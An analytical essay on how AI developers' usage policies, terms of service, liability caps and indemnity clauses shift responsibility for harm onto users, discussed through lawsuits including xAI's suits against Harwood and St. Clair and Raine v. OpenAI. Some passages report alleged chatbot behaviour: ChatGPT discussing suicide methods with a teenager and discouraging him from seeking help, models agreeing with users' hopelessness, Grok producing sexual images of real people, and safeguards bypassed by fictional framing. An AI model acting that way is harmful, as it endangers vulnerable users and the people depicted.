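Whether an act counts as misuse in the second sense still depends on whose system a person uses. The table applies four developers' current lists to the same five acts.

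| Act | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making a fake nude of a real person without consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Writing an erotic story about invented adults | Not listed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not listed |
| Drafting an honest leaflet for an election campaign | Forbidden | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Training a rival model on the system's answers | Forbidden | Forbidden without permission | Not listed | Forbidden |
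| Being cruel to the chatbot, needlessly and at length | Not listed | Forbidden | Not listed | Not listed |

The developers agree on the act that most clearly hurts somebody, but disagree about the others, whose harm is slight, disputed, or mainly to the developer's business.

OpenAI's list of past changes shows responsibility moving both ways between the company and its customers. For part of 2022, other firms needed OpenAI's review and approval before launching applications built on its models. In October of that year, OpenAI let them launch without waiting if they followed its policies. In November it stopped requiring them to register and said it would monitor for violations instead. These firms took over checks that OpenAI had previously done before launch. In October 2025, OpenAI adopted one set of rules for all its products. The version in force since 20 November 2026 restores some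 advance checks by requiring police, national security agencies and services that resell access to its models to get OpenAI's approval. It also includes a detailed ban on customers using OpenAI's models to help train substitutes for them.

*Usage policy update* (2025) added rules to Anthropic's policy on hacking and on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The current policy makes users responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow the rules, including when the agents use browsers and other tools. This is sensible for someone who uses an agent to commit fraud, but much harsher on someone whose agent breaks a rule without being told to, because Anthropic trained the model that produced the behavior.

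In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026), an entry in a database of company terms. Anthropic would have had little reason to keep the bans through that dispute if its policy were written only to protect the company. However, both Anthropic and OpenAI agree to tailored terms with some government customers, which individual users can't get.

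Google has changed its policy the least. The current version dates from December 2024, and the company said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that this revision only clarified the wording.

Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires people who download the model to promise not to break the rules "or allow others to", so a small company that builds on Llama takes on some responsibility for its own customers. Somantix Ledger's *The Rest* records that in 2026 Meta split the terms for its consumer assistant into regional versions and added six prohibitions from the EU's AI Act, including one on social scoring, to its global policy. Somantix Ledger also found that Meta had deleted six other prohibitions from the consumer terms, but couldn't tell whether they still appeared elsewhere.

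SpaceXSI's rules have changed most in tone. xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) told people they could use the service "as you see fit", so long as they were good humans, obeyed the law and did no harm. The current policy drops that phrase, and its list of prohibited uses is several times longer. It now forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons", a ban that ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) reports was in place by July 2026. The old policy already banned pornographic likenesses of people. The new clause makes it clearer that using Grok to undress someone in a picture breaks the rules, but it can't stop Grok from making the picture.

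### Whether a court would enforce the rules

Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that American courts would enforce many of these rules. Because a copyright owner can forbid copying, the owner can also permit it on conditions, and someone who breaks those conditions infringes the copyright. But Henderson and Lemley think that copyright probably doesn't protect a model's weights, because courts may see them as purely functional. It probably doesn't give developers rights in the model's output either, and most developers claim none. If a developer has no copyright in what it provides, people don't need its permission to copy it, and breaking the licence's conditions isn't copyright infringement.

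The developer could still sue for breach of contract, since two parties can make a contract about something neither of them owns. But some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. A contract also binds only the people who made it. Suppose a man uses an image model to make a fake nude of a colleague and posts it online. A stranger who shares the picture never agreed to the developer's terms, so the developer can't sue the stranger for breaking them, though other laws may apply.

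When Henderson and Lemley wrote their paper, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction, despite obvious opportunities. Nearly all openly available image models, such as Stable Diffusion, come with terms that would prohibit sexual images made without the subject's consent, and many people have used the models to make such images. It was the San Francisco City Attorney, rather than a developer, who sued companies that had modified open models for this purpose.

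A company that runs a model on its own servers can still close an account without a lawsuit. The argument matters most for open models and third parties. Henderson and Lemley think that bans on competition have an even weaker legal basis than bans on harmful use.

Businesses tend to obey usage policies regardless. Klyman expects private companies to comply even with the licences of open models, because they worry about the legal risk. Some developers may leave out such restrictions because they fear that a customer's lawyers will recommend a model without them. If so, the restrictions influence companies' decisions even without a lawsuit. Klyman adds that most users are not bad actors and don't want to produce forbidden content. That is surely true, but most of them would behave the same way without a policy, so their compliance is weak evidence that the policy works.

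### What an unenforced rule can do

Even a rule that nobody enforces can help a developer blame users. The man who made the fake nude hurt a colleague and broke an agreement that the developer had published beforehand. The developer can cite that agreement in a press statement or, as later lawsuits show, in court. It doesn't need to hold a copyright or to have monitored anyone. Klyman notes that publishing a policy costs a company nothing if it doesn't invest in enforcement. In 2024 Google disclosed that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

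The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, asked whether openly released models could make systems in areas such as health care and housing less fair. Henderson and Lemley quote Meta's reply, which cited its guides to responsible use and the high-risk uses that its Llama 2 policy prohibited. The agency had asked about the effects of releasing a model, but part of Meta's answer was a rule for the people who downloaded it, and Meta had few ways to check whether they followed it.

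Some governments require or rely on usage policies, so having one is not by itself a sign that a developer wants to shift blame to users. Klyman reports that the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose their acceptable use policies to the EU's AI Office and to firms that build on the models. The Act does not require developers to enforce those policies or to forbid any particular use.

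California's AI Transparency Act relies on licence terms more heavily. A developer that licenses its system to another company must require that company, by contract, to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. The developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed this ability. Henderson and Lemley object that legislators are trusting terms that no court has tested. At least one part of the scheme looks more secure, because the act itself requires the company to stop using the system once the developer revokes the licence, and that duty doesn't depend on copyright.

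China's interim measures of July 2023 require providers to act against people who use their systems for illegal activities, by warning them, limiting what they can do or cutting off their access. Policing users is therefore part of a provider's own legal duty, so it can't simply publish a list of prohibited uses and blame users who ignore it.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer to have statutes, rather than company rules, separate good uses of AI from bad ones. But governments, like companies, can forbid uses to protect themselves. Official guidance issued in China in February 2024, for example, lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including subverting state power.

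## How terms of service pass the cost of harm to users

Apart from the usage policy, a developer's terms of service mostly cover who pays when something goes wrong, and they apply even to users who follow every rule.

### The main clauses

OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) all offer their chatbots to consumers "as is". Under American law, a sale often carries unwritten promises, called implied warranties, such as that the product is fit for its ordinary purpose. Selling something "as is" cancels them. A subscriber who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot then has to sue on some other ground, such as negligence.

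Users also accept the risk. Anthropic tells users that using Claude is "solely at your own risk". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated in October, makes Grok's users responsible for any impact of using it, including "ensuring appropriate safeguards, testing, and monitoring are in place". These are consumer terms, and someone who uses Grok on a phone has no realistic way to test or monitor the model. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), the version in force from April, had no such sentence. Critics say that developers push the duty to prevent harm onto users, and SpaceXSI's terms do so explicitly.

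OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) also require users to check output before using or sharing it, and forbid them to treat it as their only source of facts or "as a substitute for professional advice". Anthropic and SpaceXSI have similar clauses. This is sensible advice because chatbots make mistakes, but it can also help the developer in court. Someone who sues over false information often has to show that she reasonably relied on it, and the developer can reply that she had agreed not to.

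All three developers cap what they will pay. OpenAI's cap is $100 or what the user paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Anthropic counts only the previous six months. SpaceXSI counts everything the user has paid under the terms, and lifts the cap if the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic also disclaims damages "even if the damages are foreseeable", although a maker's duty to design against misuse usually depends on whether it could foresee the misuse.

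Anthropic's and SpaceXSI's indemnity clauses make users cover the company's losses from claims related to their use of the chatbot, even if the users did nothing wrong. Suppose a woman asks Claude about a builder, Claude invents a fraud conviction, and she repeats it to her neighbours in good faith. If the builder sues Anthropic, the clause, as worded, makes her liable for the company's legal fees. OpenAI asks only businesses and organisations for an indemnity, so a company can evidently run a very popular chatbot without requiring one from individuals.

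The terms also control how a user can bring a claim. OpenAI requires arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. Users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and small claims are exempt. OpenAI and SpaceXSI both ban class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of many.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap for a user who has paid nothing | $100 | $100 | $100 |
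| Cap after two years at $20 a month | $240 | $120 | $480 |
| Must an individual user indemnify the developer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where do disputes go? | Arbitration | Courts in San Francisco | Courts in two Texas counties, with arbitration as a fallback |

Coding tools come with similar terms. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examines 14 documents covering nine such tools, including the consumer terms of OpenAI and Anthropic. Providers consistently gave users rights in the output together with responsibility for whether it was correct and lawful. GitHub, for example, made Copilot users responsible for ensuring that the code it suggested broke no law and infringed nobody's rights. The providers differed more over indemnity. Replit required users to cover any loss that resulted from their use of the platform, while Cursor limited its clause to unauthorised use,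 violations of law or other people's rights, and content that users had submitted.

Treude objects that these contracts treat any action by an AI agent as the user's own. That is reasonable when a programmer accepts one suggested line at a time, but less so when an agent rewrites half a program by itself. The study is a close reading of a small sample and did not examine whether courts would enforce the clauses.

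### An injured subscriber

Suppose a woman who has paid $20 a month for ChatGPT for two years asks it how to clear a blocked drain. Following its answer, she mixes two products that give off a poisonous gas, and she spends a week in hospital. Her medical bills and lost wages come to $60,000. If she proves that OpenAI was negligent and the arbitrator applies the cap, she gets 12 × $20 = $240, or 0.4% of her loss. She or her insurer bears the other $59,760. The same claim would be worth $120 against Anthropic, and $480 against SpaceXSI unless she could show gross negligence.

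She had no harmful aim, so she did not misuse ChatGPT in the first sense. At most, she failed to check its answer. The cap therefore shifts the cost of harm onto users even when the developer has no bad actor to blame.

Her lawyer could argue that the cap doesn't apply, because OpenAI limits its liability "under these Terms" and a negligence claim arguably arises under ordinary tort law. Anthropic and SpaceXSI prevent that argument by explicitly including negligence in their caps. Courts are also often reluctant to enforce such limits when someone has been physically injured. But few lawyers would take a case that might be worth $240, and the ban on class actions makes it harder for a thousand people with the same injury to share the cost of challenging the cap. OpenAI does allow an arbitrator to hear similar claims in batches of up to 50, once 25 or more people with the same lawyers have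 filed them.

### A third-party victim and a user with $40,000

Suppose a man uses a chatbot to run a campaign of harassment against a former colleague. She sues the developer, proves that it was careless about safeguards, and wins $2 million. The developer has to pay her the full amount, because she never agreed to the cap in its terms of service and the man couldn't give up her rights for her.

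The developer then claims the $2 million from the man under its indemnity clause, but everything he owns is worth $40,000. Even if the court lets the developer take all of it, the developer recovers 2% of what it paid and bears the remaining $1.96 million. If suing him costs more than $40,000, the developer loses money by doing so.

An indemnity clause can ruin an individual user financially while recovering little for the developer, so against ordinary people it shifts far more blame than money. It lets the company sue as a claimant and describe the harm as a debt the user owes. Against a rich user or a large business, the same clause could shift a lot of money.

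Texas law governs Grok's terms. Under the state's express negligence doctrine, courts generally won't make one party to a contract pay for the other's negligence unless the contract expressly provides for it. SpaceXSI's indemnity clause does not mention the company's own negligence, so the user might owe the company nothing if a victim won a lawsuit because the company had been careless.

### Business customers and downloadable models

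Developers indemnify some business customers. Under its *Service terms* (2026), OpenAI protects customers of its API, the interface other firms use to build its models into their products, against claims that the output infringes someone else's intellectual property. Treude notes that businesses lose this protection if, for example, they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.

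OpenAI's consumer terms don't give individuals the protection promised to business customers. Bargaining power probably explains much of the difference, since a large firm can take its business elsewhere. But even for businesses, the promise covers only claims about copyright and other intellectual property. It would not help a business whose customer got hurt by following a chatbot's advice.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* requires people who download the model to indemnify Meta against any third party's claim related to their use of it, as does the licence for Llama 3.2. If a three-person start-up builds a legal advice app on Llama, and a tenant who follows the app's advice loses her home, she might sue Meta as well as the start-up. The start-up would then owe Meta whatever the claim costs.

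This indemnity is easier to defend than one from a consumer. The start-up chose to offer legal advice and could have tested the app for that purpose, whereas Meta cannot see what the app does or switch it off. However, the clause is not limited to the start-up's own mistakes, and would seem to cover a claim about something Meta did wrong in training. And a start-up with three employees and no insurance could not pay a large claim anyway.

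### xAI's suit against Terry Harwood

On 14 July 2026 xAI tried to use its indemnity clause against a user, suing Terry Harwood, a 67-year-old from South Carolina, in a federal court in Texas. Police had arrested Harwood earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Stanciuc calls the suit apparently the first by an AI company over something a user made with its system, while Maruf, in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, more cautiously calls it one of the first. The closest precedent is a 2024 suit in which Microsoft accused a group of stealing access keys to an image generator, but Tech Brew, in *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok* (2026), saw no evidence that Harwood had hacked anything.

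xAI's 12-page complaint alleges that Harwood uploaded ordinary photographs of adults and children and used Grok to turn them into sexually explicit images. It accuses him of getting past Grok's safeguards with "misleading prompts". According to Tech Brew, xAI also calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control". These two statements fit together poorly. If Grok has safeguards that refuse some requests, then xAI controls part of what it does, and a court could ask how good the safeguards were.

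xAI's complaint accuses Harwood of breaking the terms of service and the usage policy, which forbid sexualising children and undressing real people in pictures. xAI argues that Harwood's conduct triggered his promise to cover its losses, so he should pay if his alleged victims sue the company. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material) quotes this indemnity claim at length. xAI also seeks unspecified damages and an order permanently barring Harwood from Grok. PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the company complains of "significant legal risk and reputational damage".

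When Techdirt wrote about the case a week later, none of Harwood's alleged victims appeared to have sued xAI, so the indemnity claim concerned a debt that might never arise. Any damages xAI collected from Harwood would leave less money for the people in the pictures, who could also sue him.

To show that it enforces its rules, xAI says that in 2026, up to the date of the complaint, it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, leading to at least 244 arrests. That is nearly 380 reports a day. The figures are good evidence that xAI does more than publish a list of prohibited uses. They are also evidence that the company knew how often people tried to use its products this way, which makes it harder to call Harwood's alleged conduct unforeseeable. They don't show how often Grok complied, because a report may concern an uploaded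 picture that Grok refused to alter.

Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, has long argued that users rather than platforms should be liable for what users do there, but he objects to this lawsuit. He accepts that Harwood, if guilty, did something monstrous, but complains that xAI leaves out its own part in building and promoting the machine. xAI could justify a ban and damages for Harwood's own breach without settling how far it was itself responsible. The indemnity is harder to justify because it would make him pay even for liability that resulted from xAI's own failings.

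No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026. To win on the indemnity, xAI must show that Harwood agreed to it. The clause quoted in the complaint is worded differently from the one in xAI's April 2026 terms, perhaps because an older version covered his account. Since xAI filed the suit, two judges in California have found that other Grok users never agreed to its terms.

### Whether users agreed to the terms

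Under California law, a sign-up page can bind people to terms they never read. The Ninth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the western states, restated the test in August. The page must give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and the customer must do something that clearly shows agreement, such as clicking a button. The Ninth Circuit (2025) had earlier found that people who signed up for the website JustAnswer had formed no contract with it, so they did not have to arbitrate.

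Austin Skaggs sued xAI in May 2026 over the alleged disclosure of Grok users' private information. xAI asked the court to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. According to Goldman's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, both sides accepted that the case would have to move if Skaggs had agreed to those terms. On 13 August Judge Beth Labson Freeman ruled that he had not agreed to them. Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says* reports that she found the notice of the terms too inconspicuous on both the sign-up screen and the chat screen.

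A second ruling followed on 22 October, in Rose v. X.AI. Devin Rose had opened a free Grok account in March 2025 and later paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok. He says he did not realise the subscription would renew, that he struggled to cancel it, and that xAI charged him for three more months. xAI wanted to send the case to arbitration.

Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force Arbitration in SuperGrok Auto-Renewal Class Action* (2026) describes a page with four sign-up buttons and a notice about the terms well below them, at the bottom of the screen. Rose pressed the second button, "Sign up with email". Judge Noël Wise concluded that he then had no reason to read further. She adopted the reasoning in Skaggs and refused to order arbitration.

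If a court found that Harwood had signed up through a similar page, he could make the same argument about the indemnity, but his case is in Texas, where a judge might reject it.

These rulings are about page design, so they don't protect users from the clauses for long. In the cases where the Ninth Circuit upheld similar notices, users had to tick a box or tap a button acknowledging the terms. xAI could add such a box. Rulings in other courts also depend on what users saw on the screen. Proskauer's *Online Contract Formation Turns on Design and Context* (2026) reports that one appeals court freed a consumer from an arbitration clause this year while another held a consumer to one. In a case against Cleo AI, a trial court ruled differently for different plaintiffs because they had seen different screens.

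SpaceXSI's current terms, dated five days after the Rose ruling, require arbitration if a court refuses to enforce the Texas clause. The April version had no such fallback. The fallback can't help the company against someone in Rose's position, who never accepted the contract and so never accepted its arbitration clause.

### xAI's suit against Ashley St. Clair

xAI has invoked its terms of service against a victim. Ashley St. Clair, an influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued the company in New York in January 2026, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of her without her consent. According to Fortune (2026), one showed her, a Jewish woman, in a bikini covered with swastikas. xAI almost immediately filed its own suit, arguing that its terms required her to sue in Texas.

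In April, St. Clair asked the Texas court to dismiss the case, calling it "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). Judge Reed O'Connor is presiding over both this case and the Harwood case. In the latest reported step, xAI asked him on 10 August to let the St. Clair case proceed, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

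xAI may have a sound legal argument. In 2025 a court in Connecticut enforced the Texas clause of X, Musk's social network, against a father who was suing over a post about his young daughter. Goldman (2025), in *Twitter’s TOS Formation Upheld*, calls that result unsurprising. But the reported claim against St. Clair is that she sued in the wrong state, and has nothing to do with misusing Grok. A contract that she may have accepted in order to post on X, or to try a chatbot, now gives the company grounds to sue her after its product allegedly harmed her.

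The rule that terms don't bind third-party victims is harder to apply when those victims also have accounts. In a suit against xAI described by KQED, two plaintiffs had posted the photographs that Grok allegedly altered, while a third is not alleged to use X. A choice-of-court clause might apply to the first two, but it is hard to see how it could bind the third.

### Minors, injuries and unfair terms

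Even when a user has clearly accepted the terms, a court may refuse to enforce some of them. Minors, for example, can usually cancel their contracts. Anthropic requires its users to be adults, but OpenAI and SpaceXSI accept teenagers from 13 with a parent's permission. SpaceXSI's terms also make the parent responsible for everything the child does with Grok. If a 13-year-old used Grok to forge a picture of a teacher taking drugs, and the teacher sued the company, a parent who had ticked the box giving permission could face a claim for the company's legal costs.

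Parents are challenging such terms. A suit filed against OpenAI in October 2026 on behalf of two children in Hawaii alleges that the company's terms are void for minors under California law, Bot Mutiny reports. But in a case against the gaming platform Roblox, a California court sent a claim about children's data to arbitration because the sign-up page had given clear notice, according to the National Law Review.

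Another common limit on these terms concerns physical injury. Nearly every American state has adopted some form of the Uniform Commercial Code, under which a clause limiting consequential damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumed unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. It is unclear whether a chatbot counts as goods. SpaceXSI's current terms nonetheless disclaim responsibility for personal injury "of any nature whatsoever", which the April version did not. Some legislatures also ban waivers of particular rights.

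Consumers in Europe have stronger protection. British law, for example, doesn't let a business exclude liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. SpaceXSI accepts responsibility to European consumers for loss that was reasonably foreseeable when they signed up. Anthropic tells its American users that it would not offer Claude under its terms without the limits on its liability. That may be true at the current price, but SpaceXSI evidently finds it worthwhile to offer Grok in Europe while accepting more liability there.

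All three developers' American terms limit liability only as far as the law allows. This wording helps keep a clause enforceable where its legality is uncertain, but it also means users can't tell from the contract what they could recover. An injured user who reads that her claim is worth at most $100 may never ask a lawyer whether that is true.

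## Misuse as a defence in lawsuits

A developer's terms of service bind at most the people who accepted them, but a developer can raise a user's misuse as a defence against anyone who sues, including the family of a stranger whom the user killed. American judges have dealt with this defence for decades in cases about cars, ladders and power tools, and it covers much less than the everyday meaning of "misuse". As of early December 2026, published reports showed no decision on whether it protects a chatbot's developer.

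### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict liability applies only to products, so a plaintiff who relies on it must first persuade the judge that a chatbot is a product. If the judge rules that it is a service, the plaintiff can still sue for negligence.

The best-known ruling on this came in May 2025, in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to Courthouse News, she brought claims of wrongful death, negligence and product liability against the company, its founders and Google. Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* quotes her conclusion that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in the app "rather than ideas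 or expressions within the app".

Lawyers disagree about how much Conway decided. A review on Mondaq describes the product question as still open after her order. The passage itself is more definite, but she was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim. The parties settled before anyone tested those allegations, and other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling.

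Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, interprets the order as separating the design of the chatbot from the content of its messages. This distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check but much harder to apply to the model. Suppose a developer trains a model to agree with people, and the model agrees with a lonely man that his life is hopeless. The plaintiff will call this a design flaw and the company will call it content. Both descriptions are accurate, because the flaw is a tendency to produce certain content.

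California, where OpenAI faces its largest group of lawsuits, has a less helpful precedent for plaintiffs. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected strict product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim proceed. Families suing OpenAI could likewise lose their strict product liability claims and still get a trial on negligence.

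### Defective design and foreseeable misuse

The consumer-expectations test is one of two tests that courts mostly use for a design defect. Under this test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Adam Raine's parents rely on it in their case against OpenAI, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The test works best for simple failures, such as a parked car catching fire. People may disagree about what a chatbot should do when a user who has been asking about homework starts to talk about death.

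Under the risk-utility test, the judge or jury weighs the dangers of the design against its benefits and considers whether a safer alternative was feasible at a reasonable cost. Many states require the plaintiff to identify that alternative. California's rule is more favourable to plaintiffs. Its highest court held in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978) that a plaintiff could use either test, and that once she showed that the design had caused her injury, the maker had to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks.

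For a chatbot, the alternative design might end a conversation or bring in a person after repeated talk of suicide. The company could answer that cutting off a desperate user may leave him with nobody to talk to. That is a serious answer, and evidence about which design saves more lives would settle it better than an argument about whether the user had misused the product.

Both tests cover some kinds of misuse. People open paint tins with screwdrivers, so if a screwdriver shatters when used that way, its maker can't defend itself simply by saying the tool was meant for screws. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore be considered the sole cause of the harm. The maker has to prove this, and showing that the user broke its rules isn't enough.

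A defendant in a negligence case can make a similar argument by calling the user's act a superseding cause. Courts have traditionally been more willing to accept this argument when the later act was a deliberate crime or a suicide than when it was an accident. But they usually reject it if the defendant's conduct was careless because of the risk of that very act. For example, a company that forgets to connect a burglar alarm can't escape liability by arguing that a burglar chose to break in.

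Negligence also requires a duty of care, which is often the hardest part to establish when the user has hurt somebody else. American law generally imposes no duty to protect a stranger from another person's crime. The Tarasoff case made an exception for therapists because of their relationship with their patients. Courts may also find a duty when the defendant's own conduct created the danger. In Weirum v. RKO General (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to find a disc jockey who was driving around the city. Two teenagers racing after him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's highest court upheld a verdict against the station, although nobody there had told the teenagers to speed.

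### Dividing a $10 million award

A user's wrongdoing is more likely to reduce what a developer pays than to defeat the claim altogether. Suppose a jury values a family's loss at $10 million after a user's death, and assigns 30% of the fault to the user and 70% to the developer. The family receives

$$\$10\text{ million} \times (1 - 0.30) = \$7\text{ million}$$

California applies this formula whatever the user's share of fault, so if the user was 60% at fault, the family would get $4 million. Under a 2023 Florida law, the same family would generally get nothing, because the user was more than half at fault for his own harm.

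If the user injured someone else, the victim isn't at fault, so her award stays at $10 million. The dispute is then over who pays the user's $3 million share. Suppose the user has only $40,000, and that $2 million of the award is for medical bills and lost income and $8 million is for pain and distress.

| Rule | Developer pays | Victim receives |
|---|---|---|
| The developer answers for the whole award | $10 million | $10 million |
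| Each wrongdoer pays only his own share | $7 million | $7.04 million |
| California's mixed rule | $7.6 million | $7.64 million |

Under California's rule, the developer is liable for all the medical bills and lost income, plus 70% of the award for pain and distress: $2 million + 0.70 × $8 million = $7.6 million. The table assumes that the user's $40,000 goes towards his share of the rest.

In the second row of the table, the victim bears nearly all of the user's share. She loses $100,000 for each percentage point of fault that the jury moves from the developer to a user who can't pay. A jury that wanted to punish the user might move fault this way without realising that it reduces her compensation.

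Comparative fault is the only setting where responsibility is a fixed total, since the shares must add up to 100%. However, the rule does not require the user's share to be 100%, even if he did something terrible. It is not yet known how juries would divide fault over a chatbot. A lawyer quoted in *California cases to watch in 2026* said he was particularly interested in the line between companies and their end-users, and that this kind of litigation "has not been tested".

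### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about suicide methods, including the one he used (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents say their son first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it about his life. They allege that it was discussing suicide methods with him by January 2025 and helping him plan his death by April. Newser's *OpenAI Blames Teen's 'Misuse' of ChatGPT for His Suicide* reports that they also allege it discouraged him from seeking help and assisted with a suicide note.

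The parents blame ChatGPT's design. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reported that they call his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and that their lawyers said they would prove OpenAI had rushed its chatbot to market for money. They allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, Adam, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. The ChatGPT figure is less damning than it looks, since a message urging someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide. The figure for Adam's messages may hurt OpenAI more because, if it is right, the company's own software had repeatedly detected that something was wrong.

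OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* quotes the central passage, which attributes the death, to the extent that it had any "cause", to "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Defendants can lose a defence by leaving it out of their answer, so their lawyers tend to include every defence they might want to use. This list is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI believes than the headlines implied.

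In its answer, OpenAI also said that users under 18 needed a parent's consent and, as PC Gamer reported, that its policies prohibited using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". Storyboard18's *OpenAI says teen circumvented ChatGPT safeguards before suicide* adds that the terms forbade users from bypassing safeguards. OpenAI also cited the clause telling users not to treat the chatbot as their only source of truth.

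OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. According to its statement, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people in the weeks before he died. The company also said that he had suicidal thoughts before he first used ChatGPT, and that he got past its warnings partly by claiming to be "building a character".

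Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was trying to shift blame onto the teenager and that the company had programmed its chatbot in a way that allowed these conversations. OpenAI filed its chat excerpts under seal, so the public can't check whether they support its account or the family's.

Misuse looks weak as a complete defence here. A company can hardly claim it could not foresee a suicidal user when it has written a rule about suicide, trained its chatbot to suggest hotlines and built software to flag the subject. The user's breach of the parental consent rule matters only if asking his parents would have changed what happened.

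The 100 messages help OpenAI more, because they show that the company had taken some precautions and that Adam had heard the advice. They also raise the question of why the conversation continued after the fiftieth. OpenAI can reasonably use his claim to be writing fiction to excuse one answer to a stranger, but the excuse is weaker if the same account had already triggered 200 flags.

OpenAI has better arguments about causation and duty. If Adam was suicidal before he opened ChatGPT, his parents have to show that the chatbot made a difference, which nobody can observe directly. California courts have also been cautious about holding other people liable for a suicide. In Nally v. Grace Community Church (1988), the state's highest court refused to hold that church counsellors who had advised a troubled young man had a duty to prevent suicide. The Raines can reply that those counsellors had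 at worst failed to send the man to a doctor, whereas ChatGPT is accused of helping Adam kill himself.

A lawyer who asked a jury to assign Adam a large share of the fault would have to do so in front of his parents. The jury would also have to judge him against a reasonably careful child of his age and experience, so any share it assigned might be small.

The court's reported rulings so far are procedural. A February order in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) placed Raine and eleven other suits in one coordinated proceeding. Plaintiffs in these cases allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Some of the users were adults, including Zane Shamblin, who was 23. His family blames the GPT-4o version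 of ChatGPT for his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). OpenAI can't argue that he needed parental consent, but it could ask a jury to hold him to an adult's standard of care.

Mondaq's review says the court in Raine has not resolved duty, defect or causation. At a hearing in July 2026, plaintiffs' lawyers said the number of such suits could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more. In *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, Swift (2026) expected the litigation to last for years. Families, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, were still bringing their cases to San Francisco at the start of December, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026). No report by then had given a trial date for Raine.

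### The Florida State University suit

Vandana Joshi's lawsuit over the Florida State shooting differs from Raine because the user is accused of killing other people. Her *Complaint* names Phoenix Ikner, who is charged with the murders, as a defendant alongside OpenAI, so she is not asking the court to choose between them.

According to PBS, state authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about timing, location and weapons. Joshi argues that the gunman's questions, taken together, gave reason to think he was planning an attack, possibly at the university where he studied. CyberScoop reports that she also alleges that ChatGPT's unsafe condition was a "substantial factor" in the harm, a phrase commonly used to mean that it need not have been the only cause. Elizabeth Mall has since filed a second suit in the same federal court over the shooting.

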